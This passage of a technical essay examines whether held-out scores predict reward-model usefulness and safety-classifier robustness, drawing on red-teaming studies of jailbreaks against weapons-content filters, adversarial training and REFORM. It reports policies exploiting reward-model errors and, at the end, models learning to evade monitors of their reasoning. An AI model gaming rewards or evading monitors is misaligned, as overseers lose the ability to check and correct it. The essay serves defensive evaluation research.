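where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. For the good answer, this is 0.007 with A and 0.249 with B. The less accurate reward model therefore pushes the chatbot towards the good answer about 34 times as strongly. Both sets of scores run from 0 to 1, so the difference isn't just one of scale. For best-of-n, on the other hand, A is the better choice, because it never picks the dangerous answer when a mediocre one is available.

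The better teacher also depends on the policy. If the chatbot initially gave only mediocre and dangerous answers, A would separate them by almost a full point, while B would push weakly in the wrong direction. A benchmark that ignores the policy can't capture this. The same effect might partly explain Malik and colleagues' poor results with unrelated reward models, but they didn't test that. The theorem is about the speed of improvement, so a reward model that teaches slowly could still give a good result with enough training.

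*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes scoring reward models with variants of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it would do to the policy. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors do no harm in policy-gradient training and a few even help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the variants usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with results after training, though the correlation was still weak in some cases.

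Benchmarks closer to the intended use may also better predict the results of optimisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers for a particular user, and it reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Gehrmann doubts that general reward-model benchmarks are useful, because what counts as a good answer depends on the application and on the policies of the organisation that runs it.

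A developer can use benchmark accuracy to rule out bad reward models, then do a short training run on her own policy with each remaining candidate. People can grade samples from several points in each run, including answers the reward model scored highly. If the reward keeps rising while the human grades level off or fall, the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's errors, which cannot be detected from scores on a fixed dataset.

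## Do held-out scores predict resistance to deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier?

Reinforcement learning finds a reward model's errors without anyone intending it to, but a person who wants weapon-making instructions from a chatbot looks for a filter's errors on purpose and can learn from every refusal. The harder those errors are to find, the longer the filter will resist. Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to how hard they were to find in the few experiments that measured both.

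### The average input and the worst one

Let $e(x)$ be 1 if a classifier gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. A test on sampled inputs estimates the first quantity below, while an attacker is interested in the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[e(x)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x \in S}\, e(x)$$

$D$ is the distribution the test inputs come from, and $S$ is the set of all inputs the attacker could write. The maximum is 1 if the classifier gets even one input in $S$ wrong, and a classifier that reads free text almost certainly does. Good classifiers therefore can't be distinguished from bad ones by their worst case, but they can be by how much searching it takes to find an error.

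An error that is rare among ordinary inputs can be common among the inputs that a search finds, as with best-of-n selection. For example, filter A might miss 0.1% of harmful requests, with no pattern to its misses. Filter B might miss only 0.001%, but miss every request written in one particular style out of 200, which ordinary users almost never choose. B would look a hundred times better on a random sample. But an attacker would need about 1,000 tries on average to get past A, and only about 100 to get past B by trying each style in turn.

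One practical compromise is to give attackers a fixed number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attacks, which is much stricter than averaging results across attacks. OpenAI ran this test on the model without its classifiers, but the measure would suit a classifier equally well.

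### What a clean test record guarantees

Now suppose a filter catches every one of $N$ harmful test requests. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. The *rule of three* comes from finding the miss rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 1,000 tests without a miss, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.3%. To lower that bound to one in a million, she needs about three million tests without a miss. These figures apply only if there are no misses, and a single miss in $N$ tests raises the bound to about $4.7/N$.

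Even with this guarantee, a filter that passes all 1,000 tests can still miss harmful requests. A filter with a miss rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing them all and a 95% chance of missing at least one of the next 1,000 harmful requests from the same source. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent. If a program made the 1,000 requests by rewriting 20 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 20 tests.

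More importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution that the developer sampled. An attacker may write requests that would appear once in a billion draws from that distribution. The filter could miss all of them, and the developer's test results would almost certainly be the same. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a related warning to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

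### Harder to fool, with the same test score

An early experiment measured both held-out scores and resistance to deliberate attempts to mislead on the same classifiers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had a language model continue fan fiction stories by one sentence. A classifier with 304 million parameters then had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

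The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled passages. They then used *adversarial training*, in which people or programs search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong and developers add those inputs to the training data. In the first round, contractors wrote such passages by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and in the third, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested edits. The researchers removed an ordinary example for each new one, so that every classifier was trained on the same amount of data.

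They also set a very cautious threshold, rejecting any continuation that scored above roughly 0.2%. This blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but people rated the stories nearly as highly as unfiltered ones, because the language model could write another one when a continuation was blocked. This part of the result doesn't carry over to every use, since a chatbot's filter could hardly block a quarter of harmless requests.

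The test set contained 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 involved an injury.

| Measure | Baseline classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The two classifiers are identical on the first measure, but the second classifier is about twice as hard to fool on the other two. Some of this disagreement comes from the size of the test. With two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large difference between the classifiers might not have shown up. Ziegler and colleagues point out that measuring very reliable classifiers by random sampling is expensive. But a larger test would still only measure errors on ordinary stories. A contractor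 with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one of the baseline's errors, while finding one by reading random passages would take nearly 140 hours (about 50,000 passages at ten seconds each).

The added robustness extended to a kind of attack that was new to the classifier. Finding a failure with the tool took longer after each round of training, including the first two, which used no tool-assisted examples. The passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its weaknesses were left over from earlier versions.

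Still, 26 minutes is not long, and the figure depends on who is searching. Against the later classifiers, contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implies. The researchers used the same tool with different tactics and found clearer injuries. A developer who times her own testers can't assume that a more skilled attacker will need as long.

### Filters trained from written rules

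Anthropic has since run much larger searches for ways past filters that target requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For instance, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each kind. Other programs translate or paraphrase them, or rewrite them as known *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. If the rules change, the developers can generate new training data instead of collecting it.

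This also let the researchers vary the training data without adding to it. With the number of training tokens fixed, classifiers trained on more kinds of transformation generally detected more attacks at the same false alarm rate. Variety therefore helped even without more data, as it did for the truthfulness probes trained on 41 datasets.

The paper's two main results come from different systems. The first is a prototype that the researchers opened to *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system to test it. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of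 ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

The participants also found faults outside the classifiers being tested. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on an implementation error that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the LLM grader, itself a classifier, which gave long technical answers higher scores than their usefulness justified. A fixed set of prompts might well have missed both problems.

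The second system was more practical. It raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. Its main test was automated and included 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques the researchers kept out of the training data. The guarded chatbot blocked over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one, and no single technique got answers to all ten target questions. The researchers chose the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

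Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against an improved version of the prototype. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, and refusals fell to about 1.74% of traffic. But they note that nobody had been trying to break the improved version. Attacks recorded against one version of a classifier are another held-out dataset when they are used to test a later version.

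### What happened in public

In February 2025, Anthropic put a chatbot guarded by this method online and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's updated announcement of the method, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and had more than 300,000 interactions with the chatbot. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

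The comparison is loose because the classifiers in the demonstration may not have been exactly those in the automated test. The held-out score correctly indicated that most attacks would fail, but not whether a universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic reported that 4.4% of attacks in the automated test succeeded. If each of the eight questions independently had a 4.4% chance of being answered, an attempt would succeed on all eight about once in 70 billion tries. The questions are not independent, though, because a strategy that works on one tends to work on others. The finding that no single technique got every question answered was more relevant to whether a universal jailbreak existed, but it covered only techniques that had already been listed.

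The demonstration was harder on the classifiers than real use in some ways. Participants quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company that monitors its traffic can fix a weakness after finding it. But a real attacker has more than a week to find a way past the classifiers.

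### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system by having people attack each one. The last-generation version uses separate classifiers for requests and answers. The *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the request. The two-stage version adds a light classifier as a first stage. The production version replaces that light classifier with an activation probe and averages the probe's score with the second classifier's. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to at least six of eight target questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

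| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final version is cheaper to run. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper mainly compares its refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

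The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the production version were as vulnerable as the previous generation, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different chatbots, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the programmes. The single vulnerability found in the production version took 30 hours to find, while the one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100.

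A held-out test did predict the production version's good result. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training, and set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Combining it with a small external classifier did better than either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers, probably because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. The production version, which uses this combination, had the lowest vulnerability rate under attack.

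So held-out attacks by real people may help a developer choose between designs, but the evidence is weak because it is one agreement that rests on a single vulnerability. The researchers used the test set to choose the weight of each score, though equal weights did almost as well. For the Gemini probes, by contrast, Kramár and colleagues report that improvements under ordinary distribution shift did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

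Even red-teaming tests a classifier against only a limited group of attackers. In 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version, no participant found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of such jailbreaks below about one in 190,000 attempts by the programme's participants. That bound doesn't cover experts outside the programme, who did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

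### Training a reward model on its own failures

Human searches are slow and must be repeated whenever the classifier changes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) automates the search with REFORM, a method that uses a reward model's own scores to find its errors.

To find good answers that score too low, REFORM starts with a language model that has learned to give preferred answers. The language model writes one token at a time, and at each step REFORM considers only its $k$ most probable next tokens. It then picks the token $t$ that minimises

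$$r(x, y, t) - \alpha \ln \pi(t \mid x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer so far, $r$ the reward model's score for the answer with $t$ added, and $\pi$ the token's probability. The first term lowers the score, and the second keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour improbable tokens if $\alpha$ is positive.) A mirrored procedure looks for bad answers that score too high. REFORM keeps an altered answer if it reverses the correct ranking of the original pair, labels it according to the language model that wrote it, and adds it to the training data.

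The search covers only the 5% of original pairs on which the reward model is most confident, because earlier work suggests that such pairs influence training most. The extra data enlarged the training sets by about 10%. People don't check the new labels, so if the language model writes a poor answer where it should have written a good one, the reward model learns the mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang had two LLM judges assess how often the answers were of the intended kind, and they suggest adding human labels in practice.

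To test whether the training helped with other failures, the REFORM paper altered test answers in four ways that the method was given no information about, including added length and changes in capitalisation. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones and than models trained with RRM, which used about seven times as much data, though they did slightly worse on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be noise.

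The gain therefore extended to some of the four new kinds of failure, but not all. The alterations were also fixed in advance, so this was a held-out transfer test, not a fresh search. A stricter test would run the search again on the retrained reward model and measure how much harder it had become to find failures, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their contractors. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim universal robustness, and they note that generating every possible failure in text may be infeasible.

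### When the monitored model can evade the monitor

A classifier can be misled by the model it monitors as well as by users. In training, a model can learn to produce outputs or activations that a particular monitor misses, even if that monitor did well on held-out data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.
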